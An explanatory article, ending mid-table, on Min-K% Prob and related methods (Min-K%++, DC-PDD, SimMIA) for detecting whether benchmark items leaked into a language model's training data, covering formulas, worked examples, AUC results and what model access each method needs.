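# Min-K% Prob: detecting benchmark contamination from a language model's least likely tokens

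## Benchmark contamination and the traces of training in token probabilities

Min-K% Prob is a method for judging whether a particular text was in a large language model's training data. It uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of that text. Researchers use it, among other things, to check whether questions from a published test leaked into the training data.

A benchmark is a published, fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. MMLU has thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, GSM8K has school-level word problems in arithmetic, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people use them to choose between models. A score is useful only so far as it predicts how the model will do on questions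 outside the set. If the training data contained the questions and their answers, the model may repeat memorised answers, and the score will overstate its ability. This is called benchmark contamination. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any leakage of evaluation data into training data.

Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect much of their training text by crawling the web, where benchmarks are published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, and later question-and-answer training sets contain material taken from it. Some developers also add test items to the training data on purpose.

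The effect can be large. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models (models that have been through only pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text) a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep generating after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same test set, complete with reference answers, though none of them appeared in the input. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, including the original misspelling "examble" in one HumanEval problem. When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh because a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, so the 16.6 points it removes are in doubt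 but not necessarily false.

Leakage this lopsided may be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analysed item-by-item responses from 47 public models, after checking its measure on 74 models with known amounts of contamination. It concluded that contamination among the public models is largely uniform, so it raises scores without changing the ranking. The ranking changes when one model has seen far more than its rivals, and ERNIE looks like such a case, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points under the same correction. But even uniform contamination distorts absolute scores, which matter to anyone who wants to know whether a model has reached some level of skill rather than which model is best. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks it had published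 in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and growing contamination.

### Searching the corpus

Anyone with the training corpus can search it for the benchmark. The best-known method comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The researchers lowercased the text, removed punctuation and split each test item into overlapping runs of 13 words, or fewer for benchmarks with shorter items. If any run appeared in the corpus, they treated the item as potentially contaminated. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls this a binary measure, because a single shared run is enough to flag an item.

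The rule produces both false positives and false negatives. It flagged more than 90% of the items in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but on inspection the corpus contained only the source passages, not the questions or answers. It can also miss a reworded question, which may share no run of 13 words with the original. The choice of 13 is also a convention. Ravaut and colleagues record runs of 8 words for GPT-2, 50 characters for GPT-4 and 10 tokens for Llama 2, so contamination percentages are hard to compare across developers.

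Most outsiders cannot run even a flawed search of the corpus, because most developers do not release it. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, looked at the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on openness and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers set during training) are not much better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the open-source definition. Some developers do release the data with the model, as a Swiss public consortium did. For nearly all other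 models, an outside auditor has to work from the model's behaviour.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and perplexity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens before it. To score an existing text, an auditor feeds it to the model and records the probability of each token that actually comes next, without needing the model to generate anything.

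Take the sentence "The baker sold warm bread", with one token per word and invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| baker | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| sold | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| warm | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| bread | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero for a token given probability 1 and falls further below zero the less probable the token is. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of the whole sentence is the product of the five token probabilities, which is one in a million. Such products soon become too small to handle, so log-probabilities are added instead. Their sum here is −13.8, or an average of −2.76 per token.

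Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed, which here is e^2.76, or about 15.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among roughly 16 equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

Pretraining works on these same quantities. The model processes a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token that actually came next slightly more probable. The algorithm tries to reduce the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of these tokens and equals the logarithm of perplexity. So a text in the training data tends to have a lower perplexity than it would have had if the developer had left it out.

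In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, the largest with 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition problems, into the training text. Loss on the reference solutions fell as the number of copies rose. They then fitted curves to estimate the lowest loss that each mixture would allow with unlimited computing power. For the clean corpus this floor was 3.594, a perplexity of about 36. With 316 copies it was 0.035, a perplexity barely above 1, at which the model is almost certain of every next token. Contamination affected the loss at far fewer copies than it affected the scores. One copy brought nearly all the models below the clean floor, while the share of problems solved stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped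 at around 100.

The contamination in this experiment was heavy. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so a single copy made up about one token in 5,000. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, it would be one in 700,000. Larger models memorise contaminated text more readily, but Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text weakens its effect. A single copy in a commercial model's corpus probably leaves a much fainter trace than it would here.

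A more basic difficulty is that the probability of a text depends on how ordinary the text is as well as on whether the model has seen it. A list of the days of the week will have a low perplexity in any competent model, whether or not that exact list was in the corpus, and an eccentric poem may keep a high one even after the model has trained on it. Schaeffer and colleagues could compare models that had seen the test set with otherwise similar models that had not, but an auditor usually has only one model and so observes only the combined effect.

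### Members, non-members and error rates

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and the rest non-members. Methods based on probability give each text a score and classify it as a member if the score is above some threshold. Fu and colleagues state the assumption behind these methods, which is that members get higher probabilities than non-members and some threshold separates the two groups. In practice the groups overlap, and how well a method works depends on how much they do.

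Researchers measure the overlap on texts they already know to be members or non-members. Suppose they score 5 members and 20 non-members, which makes 100 pairs of one member and one non-member. The five members outscore 20, 19, 16, 12 and 5 of the non-members. The member scores higher in 72 of the 100 pairs, so the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.72. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

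The AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it requires no threshold, but it is of limited help to someone about to accuse a developer. That person has to pick a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. A false-positive rate of 5% allows one of the 20 non-members to be flagged. At that threshold, two of the five members outscore at least 19 non-members and are also flagged, so the true-positive rate is 40%. Now suppose that another method's members outscore 18, 18, 16, 12 and 8 non-members. The wins again add up to 72 and the AUC is again 0.72, but no member clears the 5% threshold, so the true-positive rate is zero. Even a 5% false-positive rate is generous, since it would produce about 250 false alarms on a completely clean benchmark the size of MATH's test set.

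### Four kinds of exposure

So far "seen" has meant that the exact text was in the corpus. Fu and colleagues leave the matter open in their formal definition. They call an item seen if the training data contain at least one text that counts as the same item, and researchers must decide for themselves what counts. The choice matters a good deal for benchmarks. Here is an invented school-maths question, with the forms in which a model might meet it or something close to it:

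| Kind of exposure | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | A baker packs 6 rolls into each bag. She fills 14 bags and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake? |
| Paraphrase | After filling 14 bags with 6 rolls apiece, a baker still has 5 rolls on the counter. What was the total number she baked? |
| Conceptual similarity | A gardener plants 8 tulip bulbs in each of 11 rows and has 3 bulbs left. How many bulbs did he buy? |
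| Answer only | Worksheet 7, question 3: 6 × 14 + 5 = 89 |

The original question has 24 words, so it contains twelve 13-word sequences, and a corpus search for any of them would find a verbatim copy. The longest sequence it shares with the paraphrase is "has 5 rolls", so the same search would miss the paraphrase. But training on the paraphrase and its answer would expose a model to the same problem and solution.

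*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) draws much the same distinctions under the names exact, semantic-level and domain-level contamination. Answer-only exposure does not fit this scheme because it concerns which part of an item leaked. It is also common for a question to leak without its answer, and Ravaut and colleagues distinguish this from leakage of both.

People disagree about whether conceptual similarity is contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* counts it as contamination, and gives the example of a model trained on a random half of a benchmark and tested on the other half. Xiao and Cheng, however, used a model trained only on a benchmark's official training questions as their uncontaminated control. Qin and colleagues use a separate word, "benchmaxxing", for when developers train a model on look-alike questions without using the test items. The answer depends largely on what the score is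 meant to show. Practice on similar problems is fair if the score is meant to show that a model can do school arithmetic, but it overstates the model's ability if the score is meant to show reasoning in general.

Verbatim exposure is the most favourable case for a method that works from token probabilities, because the model has trained on the exact sequence of tokens that the auditor later scores. Perplexity is still a crude measure of exposure, because it averages over every token, including the many that any good model predicts easily, like "bread" after "warm". In October 2023, Shi, Ajith and colleagues proposed Min-K% Prob in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. Their method uses only the least likely tokens in a text. They hypothesised that a text the model has not seen will probably contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and that a text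 it has seen is less likely to contain any.

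## How the score is computed and how variants change it

To compute the Min-K% score of a text, an auditor runs the text through the model once and records the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. The first token has nothing before it, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, add a special start-of-text token in front. The auditor then averages the lowest k per cent of the log-probabilities. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the auditor classifies the text as part of the training data.

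For a text x with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, Shi and colleagues write the score as:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum includes only the k per cent of tokens with the lowest probability, and E is the number of those tokens. A score near zero means that the model found even the least likely tokens in the text fairly likely, which counts as evidence that it trained on the text.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix flips the sign of the score. It adds up negative log-probabilities, so a high value points to a non-member. It also omits the division by E, so a long text would get a larger total than a short one because it has more tokens. The formula in the main text is therefore safer to use. An implementation also needs a rounding rule, since 20% of a 24-token question is 4.8 tokens.

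Many earlier membership tests compared the model under audit with a reference model trained on similar data, to estimate how predictable the text was in general. Shi and colleagues considered this impractical for pretraining data, because outsiders seldom have data like the developer's and training another large model on it would cost too much. Their score therefore uses only the audited model's raw probabilities and does not adjust for how predictable the text is in general. The two variants described below try to add that adjustment without training a reference model.

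### The choice of k

Shi and colleagues tried k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a held-out validation set with one large model from Meta's LLaMA family. They found that 20 worked best and used it in all their experiments. Later researchers have mostly done the same. For example, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still uses 20 as the common setting. Testing five values on one model is weak evidence for a general default.

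At k = 100, the auditor keeps every token, so the score is the average log-probability of all the tokens. *PDR* (2026) lists this average as a separate detection score called the loss-based score. It ranks texts in the reverse order of perplexity. It is the natural baseline for Min-K% because any advantage Min-K% has over it must come from selecting the unlikely tokens.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied k while developing *Min-K%++*, a variant of the method. They used a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters and WikiMIA, a test set that Shi and colleagues built from older and newer Wikipedia articles about events. The AUC of Min-K% ranged from 0.636 to 0.680 depending on k. The 0.680 was on the shortest excerpts, which are 32 words long, where the ordinary average over all tokens reached 0.675. The best k therefore scored 0.005 higher than the ordinary average, and the worst k tested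 scored about 0.04 lower.

Even the best figures may be slightly too high. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) wrote that because the test sets had no validation data, they tried ten values of k from 10 to 100 and reported the best result for each method. In the 2025 version, they instead mention recommended settings and a held-out validation set, but the WikiMIA averages are the same. An auditor testing an unfamiliar model has no labelled texts for finding the best k and would have to choose it in advance.

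### Two texts with the same perplexity

Suppose a model gives these log-probabilities to two invented texts of ten tokens each:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −6.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −4.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Text B | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −2.9 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both rows add up to −14.5, so both texts have an average of −1.45 and a perplexity of about 4.3. An auditor who looked only at perplexity could not tell them apart. But text A is very predictable except for two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of about 0.2% and 0.8%. Text B is moderately predictable throughout, and its least likely token has a probability of 5.5%.

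With k = 20 the auditor keeps two tokens from each text. Text A scores (−6.2 − 4.8) / 2 = −5.5, and text B scores (−2.9 − 2.3) / 2 = −2.6. A threshold of −4 would classify B as a member and A as a non-member. The gap depends heavily on k:

| k | Text A | Text B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.20 | −2.90 | 3.30 |
| 20 | −5.50 | −2.60 | 2.90 |
| 30 | −4.03 | −2.20 | 1.83 |
| 50 | −2.66 | −1.84 | 0.82 |
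| 100 | −1.45 | −1.45 | 0.00 |

A wider gap is not necessarily better, because a smaller k makes the score depend more on one or two words, which may be unlikely for reasons unrelated to training. Concluding that B was in the training data also requires more than the arithmetic, since it depends on the hypothesis that exposure shows up mainly in a text's least likely tokens.

### Why the tail might carry more evidence

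The hypothesis rests partly on the fact that some details of a text are arbitrary. In the invented question about the baker who fills 14 bags with rolls, any competent model will give "bags" a high probability after "She fills 14", because the previous sentence mentions a bag. But nothing earlier in the question determines the number 14, so if a model gives "14" a high probability, prior exposure to the question is one of the few good explanations. Numbers, names and odd word choices tend to be the least likely tokens in a text, and they are also the hardest to predict from general competence.

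Likely tokens also have little room to improve. A token with log-probability −0.1 can rise by at most 0.1, however often the model trains on it, while a token at −6.2 can rise by 6.2. Suppose training on text A lifted its two unlikely tokens to a probability of 10% each and left the other eight unchanged. The Min-20% score would rise from −5.5 to −2.3, while the ordinary average would rise only from −1.45 to −0.81.

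The bigger rise in the Min-K% score helps only if it reduces the overlap between the scores of members and non-members, because an auditor can always use a finer threshold for the ordinary average. The other 80% of tokens vary between texts with style and subject, so including them in the average may blur the signal. But the unlikely tokens also vary a great deal between texts, so only measurements can settle which effect is larger.

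The measurements give the hypothesis modest support. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared Min-K% with the ordinary average on WikiMIA, averaging the results over five models. With Min-K%, the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.678 on 32-word excerpts, from 0.633 to 0.663 on 64-word excerpts, and from 0.674 to 0.710 on 128-word excerpts. On MIMIR, a harder test set in which members and non-members come from the same collections, the gain was at most 0.010. Longer excerpts do not always produce a larger gain. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested an OpenAI GPT-3 model on 512-word excerpts from books, Min-K% reached 0.639 and perplexity 0.635.

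The hypothesis can fail on a particular text in at least three ways. One is that a text the model has never seen may contain no unlikely tokens, because its wording is plain or formulaic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up pair of sentences. The unseen one uses common words such as "boys" and "great" and scores −0.88, while the seen one includes "erudite" and "conundrum" and scores −2.94, so Min-K% ranks them the wrong way round. Benchmark questions seem especially prone to this, since many follow a template ("How many … are left?") that will have appeared thousands of times in other questions the model was trained on.

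The reverse error is to miss a text that was in the training data because it has rare names or unusual phrasing. Suppose one pass over a document raises the probability of an obscure surname from one in a million to one in ten thousand. This hundredfold increase moves the log-probability from −13.8 to −9.2, but a token at −9.2 still lowers the score a lot. The auditor can see only the probability after training, not how much it rose. Zhang, Sun and colleagues accept that rare and hard-to-learn training texts could be difficult for every method, including their own.

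Short texts cause a different problem because their scores depend on very few tokens. At one token per word, the score for the baker question would depend on four or five tokens, and the score for text A depends on only two. If the writer of text A had chosen a more predictable eighth word, with a log-probability of −0.5 instead of −4.8, the Min-20% score would have risen from −5.5 to −3.65. This is above the threshold of −4, so the text would have been classified as a member instead of a non-member, even though the model's training data would be the same.

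### Min-K%++: comparing a token with its alternatives

Zhang, Sun and colleagues start from an ambiguity in the raw probability. A probability of 0.2 might belong to the most likely token at a position where many continuations are possible, or to a distant runner-up where the model strongly favours something else. Min-K% treats these cases alike. Their variant, Min-K%++, compares the log-probability of the actual token with those of all the tokens that could have stood in its place:

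z = (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μ) / σ

μ = Σ p(v) log p(v)

σ = √( Σ p(v) × (log p(v) − μ)² )

Here p(v) is the probability of token v at that position, and both sums run over the whole vocabulary. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ are weighted by the model's own probabilities, so the tens of thousands of tokens that are very unlikely to come next barely affect them. The negative of μ is the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is at that position. The auditor computes z for every token in the text and averages the lowest k per cent of the values. Because the tokens are selected by z, they may differ from the ones Min-K% would select.

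For example, a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has log-probabilities of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Their weighted mean is 0.5 × (−0.69) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −1.03, and their standard deviation is 0.365. If the text continues with the third token, that token's score is (−1.61 + 1.03) / 0.365, or about −1.59.

Now suppose the token again has probability 0.2, but eight other tokens have probability 0.1 each. The log-probability is still −1.61, but the mean falls to −2.16 and the standard deviation to 0.277, so the score is +2.0. An obscure surname in a training document might score high for the same reason, since its probability may be tiny yet higher than that of any other name that would fit.

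Dividing by σ gives heavy weight to confident predictions that turn out wrong. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the likely one scores 0.1 and the unlikely one −9.9. So the lowest z values tend to come from places where the model strongly favoured a different token, rather than places where it was uncertain.

The paper offers a theoretical reason to look for peaks of this kind. Pretraining, which raises the probability of the training text, is a form of maximum-likelihood training. Imagine that the inputs were continuous, like the brightness of pixels, so that one could nudge them slightly in any direction. Drawing on an earlier proof by Koehler and colleagues, Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that maximum-likelihood training then approximately minimises the following quantity, averaged over the training examples:

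½‖ψ(x)‖² + Σ ∂ψᵢ(x)/∂xᵢ

ψ(x) is the gradient of log p(x), which measures how steeply the log-probability changes with each component of the input. Minimizing the squared gradient flattens the slope at the training examples. Minimizing the sum of second derivatives pushes that sum below zero, so the log-probability curves downwards. A point with no slope and downward curvature is a local maximum. By this argument, a training example should lie at or near one, where altering any one component makes the input less likely.

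To check this, they took an image generator trained on small photographs and altered single pixels in its training images. In the examples they plot, the original pixel value had the highest likelihood. But the plots contain only training images, so they don't show whether the same is true of photographs outside the training set.

The larger gap is that the argument relies on continuous data, such as pixel values, while text is made of discrete tokens. There is no token a tiny distance from "bread", so the derivatives in the argument have no direct meaning for text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead compare each token with the rest of the vocabulary, and assume that training tokens will usually have a higher probability than many of the alternatives. This seems a reasonable heuristic, but the proof does not cover it. The comparison also does not distinguish text the model was trained on from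 text it can predict through ordinary competence. After "The capital of France is", any good model will give "Paris" a much higher probability than the alternatives, whichever documents it learned the fact from.

Min-K%++ nonetheless performed much better than Min-K% on WikiMIA. Averaged over five models, it raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.783 on 32-word excerpts, from 0.663 to 0.786 on 64 words and from 0.710 to 0.772 on 128 words. Both corrections contributed. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, subtracting the mean alone raised the AUC from 0.680 to 0.773, dividing by the standard deviation alone raised it to 0.750, and doing both raised it to 0.848. The choice of k also matters less than it does for Min-K%, with the AUC staying between 0.821 and 0.848.

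Three of the five models come from the LLaMA family, however, and they account for most of the improvement. The 2024 version of the paper has results for ten models, again including three from LLaMA. Separate averages for the two groups look like this:

| Excerpt length | LLaMA, Min-K% | LLaMA, Min-K%++ | Other seven, Min-K% | Other seven, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 words | 0.698 | 0.847 | 0.664 | 0.698 |
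| 64 words | 0.681 | 0.847 | 0.658 | 0.704 |
| 128 words | 0.730 | 0.822 | 0.700 | 0.715 |

Outside LLaMA, the gain is between 1.5 and 4.6 points, and one model showed no gain on the longest excerpts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues present the improvement as holding across models, which is fair about its direction but obscures how much its size varies. They do not explain why LLaMA differs so much.

Min-K%++ compares less favorably with Min-K% at a strict threshold. On 32-word excerpts, with false positives held to 5%, switching to Min-K%++ raised the share of members detected from 22% to 37% in the LLaMA models. In the other seven models the share fell from 20% to 16%, with a drop in every one. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) says that Min-K%++ depends less on text length than the original method and fluctuates less on short texts. The AUCs partly support this, but an auditor who wanted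 few false accusations on short texts would have done better with plain Min-K% on most of these models.

On MIMIR, the advantage of Min-K%++ ranged from −0.2 points for the smallest model to 2.8 for the largest, where it reached an AUC of 0.587. The trend with size is encouraging, though 0.587 is still close to guessing. Min-K%++ also requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, not only that of the token in the text. The related *Gap-K%* (2026) measures the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

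### DC-PDD: correcting for how common a word is

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem of plain wording directly. Their divergence-based calibration method, DC-PDD, uses the tendency of language models to give common tokens higher probabilities than rare ones. A high probability for "great" is thus weaker evidence of exposure than the same probability for "conundrum". They adapted the idea from a theory in document search, in which a word is more informative about a document the more its frequency there differs from its frequency in the whole collection.

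In place of the developer's corpus, the auditor counts words in a public one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used about 15 gigabytes of web text in the same language as the text under test. The estimated frequency of a token x is

q(x) = (count of x + 1) / (N + V)

where N is the number of tokens in the public corpus and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The added 1 prevents a frequency of zero for tokens that never occur there. Each token in the text then gets the value

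α = −p(x) × log q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives the token in its context. Suppose "the" makes up one token in 20 of the public corpus, so that −log q is 3.0, and "conundrum" makes up one in a million, so that −log q is 13.8. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, "the" is worth 1.5 and "conundrum" 6.9. Even at a probability of 0.1, "conundrum" would be worth 1.4, nearly as much as "the" at 0.5.

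DC-PDD caps each token's α at a, so that a few tokens cannot dominate the score. It counts only the first occurrence of each token, because a word that has already appeared in a text is more likely to appear again, whether or not the model has trained on that text. The score is the average of the remaining values, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training data. Unlike Min-K%, DC-PDD does not select the lowest k per cent.

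Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend a cap of a = 0.01. In the example above, "the" reaches that cap once its probability passes about 0.3%, and "conundrum" at about 0.07%. Every token above its limit contributes the same 0.01, so the score depends mostly on how many different tokens fall below their limits. DC-PDD then returns to measuring the least likely tokens, but with lower limits for rare words. With a = 10, which they used for GPT-3, few tokens reach the cap and the weighting by rarity has its full effect. This probably explains why, in a separate experiment, the cap made no significant difference for GPT-3 but helped with both of the Chinese models.

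They tested DC-PDD on WikiMIA and on two sets of 512-word excerpts. BookMIA, also by Shi and colleagues, consists of passages from books, and PatentMIA, which they built themselves, of Chinese patents. All three sets tell members from non-members by date. The AUCs were:

| Test set | Model | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | DC-PDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | GPT-3 | 0.639 | not possible | 0.725 |
| PatentMIA | Baichuan-13B | 0.643 | 0.625 | 0.699 |
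| PatentMIA | Qwen1.5-14B | 0.637 | 0.630 | 0.689 |
| WikiMIA | OPT-6.7B | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.677 |
| WikiMIA | Pythia-6.9B | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.698 |
| WikiMIA | Llama-13B | 0.715 | 0.838 | 0.697 |
| WikiMIA | GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.766 |

DC-PDD gains five to nine points on books and patents. On WikiMIA it is nearly level with Min-K% for three models and slightly behind for Llama-13B, the one model where Min-K%++ is far ahead. On patents, Min-K%++ scores below Min-K%, which it was meant to improve. The ranking of the three scores evidently depends on the model and the kind of text, which makes it hard for an auditor to choose one in advance.

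The evidence for DC-PDD is stronger at a false-positive rate of 5%, where it detected more members than Min-K% in all seven rows. The share detected rose from 20% to 34% for GPT-3 and from 16% to 27% for Qwen1.5-14B, though most members still went undetected.

Some of this success depends on tuning the cap, a. For GPT-3, the AUC was 0.725 with a = 10 but only 0.676 with the recommended 0.01, which cuts the gain over Min-K% by more than half. For Baichuan-13B, it was 0.699 with 0.01 and between 0.645 and 0.664 with the four other values. Both main results use the value that scored best on the same test set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to set the cap. The choice of public corpus matters much less. For Pythia-6.9B, replacing 10 gigabytes of general web text with the same amount of legal text lowered the AUC only from 0.698 to 0.688.

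Correcting for general word frequency could also mislead on benchmarks. "Hypotenuse" is rare on the web but easy to predict in a question about a right-angled triangle. With a loose cap, DC-PDD would count that prediction as strong evidence of exposure, even if the model had learned the word from other geometry problems. A tight cap limits this error because the token then counts for no more than any other. It is hard to say how often this would matter, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on encyclopaedia articles, books and patents, not on exam questions.

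## What the auditor must be able to read from the model

Min-K%, Min-K%++ and DC-PDD all start from the probability that the model gives to each token of a text the auditor has chosen. The auditor therefore needs an interface that accepts a text and returns a probability for every token in it. Commercial interfaces often return probabilities only for text that the model generates, or no probabilities at all.

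### Supplied text and generated text

Suppose an auditor wants the probability of each word after the first in "The baker sold warm bread". The auditor sends "The baker sold warm", and the model continues with "rolls". An interface that reports probabilities only for generated text returns the probability of "rolls", but not of "bread" or the words in the input. Cutting the sentence off at a different word doesn't solve the problem, because the model may again generate something else.

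Some interfaces also list the few most likely tokens at each position. A list of five would include "bread", which had a probability of 0.50. But a Min-K% score depends on the least likely tokens in the text, which a short list leaves out. If the fifth token on the list has a probability of 0.03, the auditor knows only that a missing token has a log-probability no higher than −3.5. It could be −4 or −12, which would give very different scores.

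The auditor may be able to work around this limit if users can make particular tokens more likely. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its older text-completion interface, describes a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit, the raw value from which the model computes the token's probability. Adding b multiplies the token's odds by e^b. With b = 10, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rise to about 69% and appear on the list, and the auditor could divide its odds by e^10 to recover the original probability. This works only if the interface reports probabilities after the adjustment, and it takes a separate request for every token.

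Min-K%++ needs far more probabilities from the model than Min-K%, because it compares each token's probability with those of every other token in the vocabulary. For Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, the 24-word question about the baker's rolls would require 24 probabilities for Min-K% and about 3.6 million for Min-K%++, assuming one token per word. This is presumably why Zhang, Zhang and colleagues could compute Min-K% and DC-PDD for GPT-3 but not Min-K%++.

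### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

Shi and colleagues described Min-K% as a black-box method, although they assumed that the auditor can compute token probabilities for any text. They followed earlier research on membership inference, which used "black-box" to mean that an attacker could query a model without seeing inside it. Under that definition, token probabilities are part of the model's output.

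The term "black-box" became confusing once many language models were available only through interfaces that return text. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) uses it for this text-only access. The paper calls access "gray-box" if the auditor can also see token probabilities, or even just how the model splits text into tokens. White-box access includes the weights and everything the model computes from them.

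| Access | What the auditor can obtain | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Generated text | Repeated sampling |
| Gray-box, generated text | Probabilities of the tokens the model generates | Better estimates from sampling |
| Gray-box, supplied text | Probability of every token in a chosen text | Perplexity, Min-K%, DC-PDD |
| Gray-box, full vocabulary | Probability of every possible token at each position | Min-K%++ as well |
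| White-box | Weights and internal activations | All of the above, further training, study of activations |

Min-K% requires the model's token probabilities, which a developer can return while keeping the parameters private. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) therefore overstates the requirement when it says that Min-K% needs access to the parameters.

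### Which models still allow it

Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute all of these scores, so Samuel and colleagues could report Min-K% values for Meta's LLaMA 3 on eight benchmarks but had none for GPT-4 or Claude 3.

Auditors could once use Min-K% Prob on some closed models. In 2023 Shi and colleagues scored excerpts from books with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model available through OpenAI's Completions interface. OpenAI withdrew that model on 4 January 2024 and had no plans to add new models to the interface. Three models remained, and OpenAI's list of retirement dates, *Deprecations*, gave their last day as 28 September 2026. By November OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, so they are almost certainly gone.

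The Completions interface still returns log-probabilities for generated tokens and up to five alternatives at each position, according to its reference page. It can also repeat the user's prompt in its output, but the page does not state that it returns probabilities for the repeated text.

More recent models differ in what an auditor can read from them. Yi and Li found that GPT-4.1 mini returned log-probabilities for the tokens it generated, while for GPT-5-Chat they could see only how text was split into tokens. They had no Min-K% scores for GPT-5-Chat, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they describe text-only access as typical of commercial interfaces. All of these models date from 2025, so they are only indirect evidence of what the three companies' interfaces return in late 2026. OpenAI shut down GPT-5-Chat in July 2026 and plans to retire GPT-4.1 mini in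 January 2027.

A developer willing to give an auditor private access to the probabilities could also search its own training corpus for the benchmark, which would give more direct evidence of a verbatim copy. Min-K% is therefore most useful for models with public weights and undisclosed training data.

### Estimating membership from generated text

Yi and Li's method, SimMIA, tries to make up for the missing probabilities by sampling. It gives the model the first word of a text and asks for the next word up to 100 times, then repeats this with the first two words, the first three and so on. Each request contains the true text up to that point, so a wrong guess does not affect later ones. The simplest version estimates a word's probability as the share of samples that match it, with a small correction to avoid zeros.

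These estimates are least accurate for the unlikely tokens that Min-K% relies on. A token with a probability of 0.2% has about an 82% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, and if it doesn't appear, the auditor can't tell it from a token with a probability of one in a million. The main version of SimMIA therefore gives partial credit for words with similar meanings, so "loaves" would get some credit where the text has "bread". For numbers in mathematical text, Yi and Li went back to exact matches, since a number close to the right one is still wrong.

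SimMIA then repeats the sampling with several known non-members placed before the text. This tends to reduce members' scores by a larger proportion than non-members' scores, and SimMIA uses the relative drop as its membership score. For a 32-word text, the two rounds require about 6,200 sampled words, whereas Min-K% needs a single pass through the model.

Averaged over four open-weight models on WikiMIA, the AUCs were:

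| Excerpt length | Min-K% | SimMIA, exact matches | SimMIA, partial credit | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
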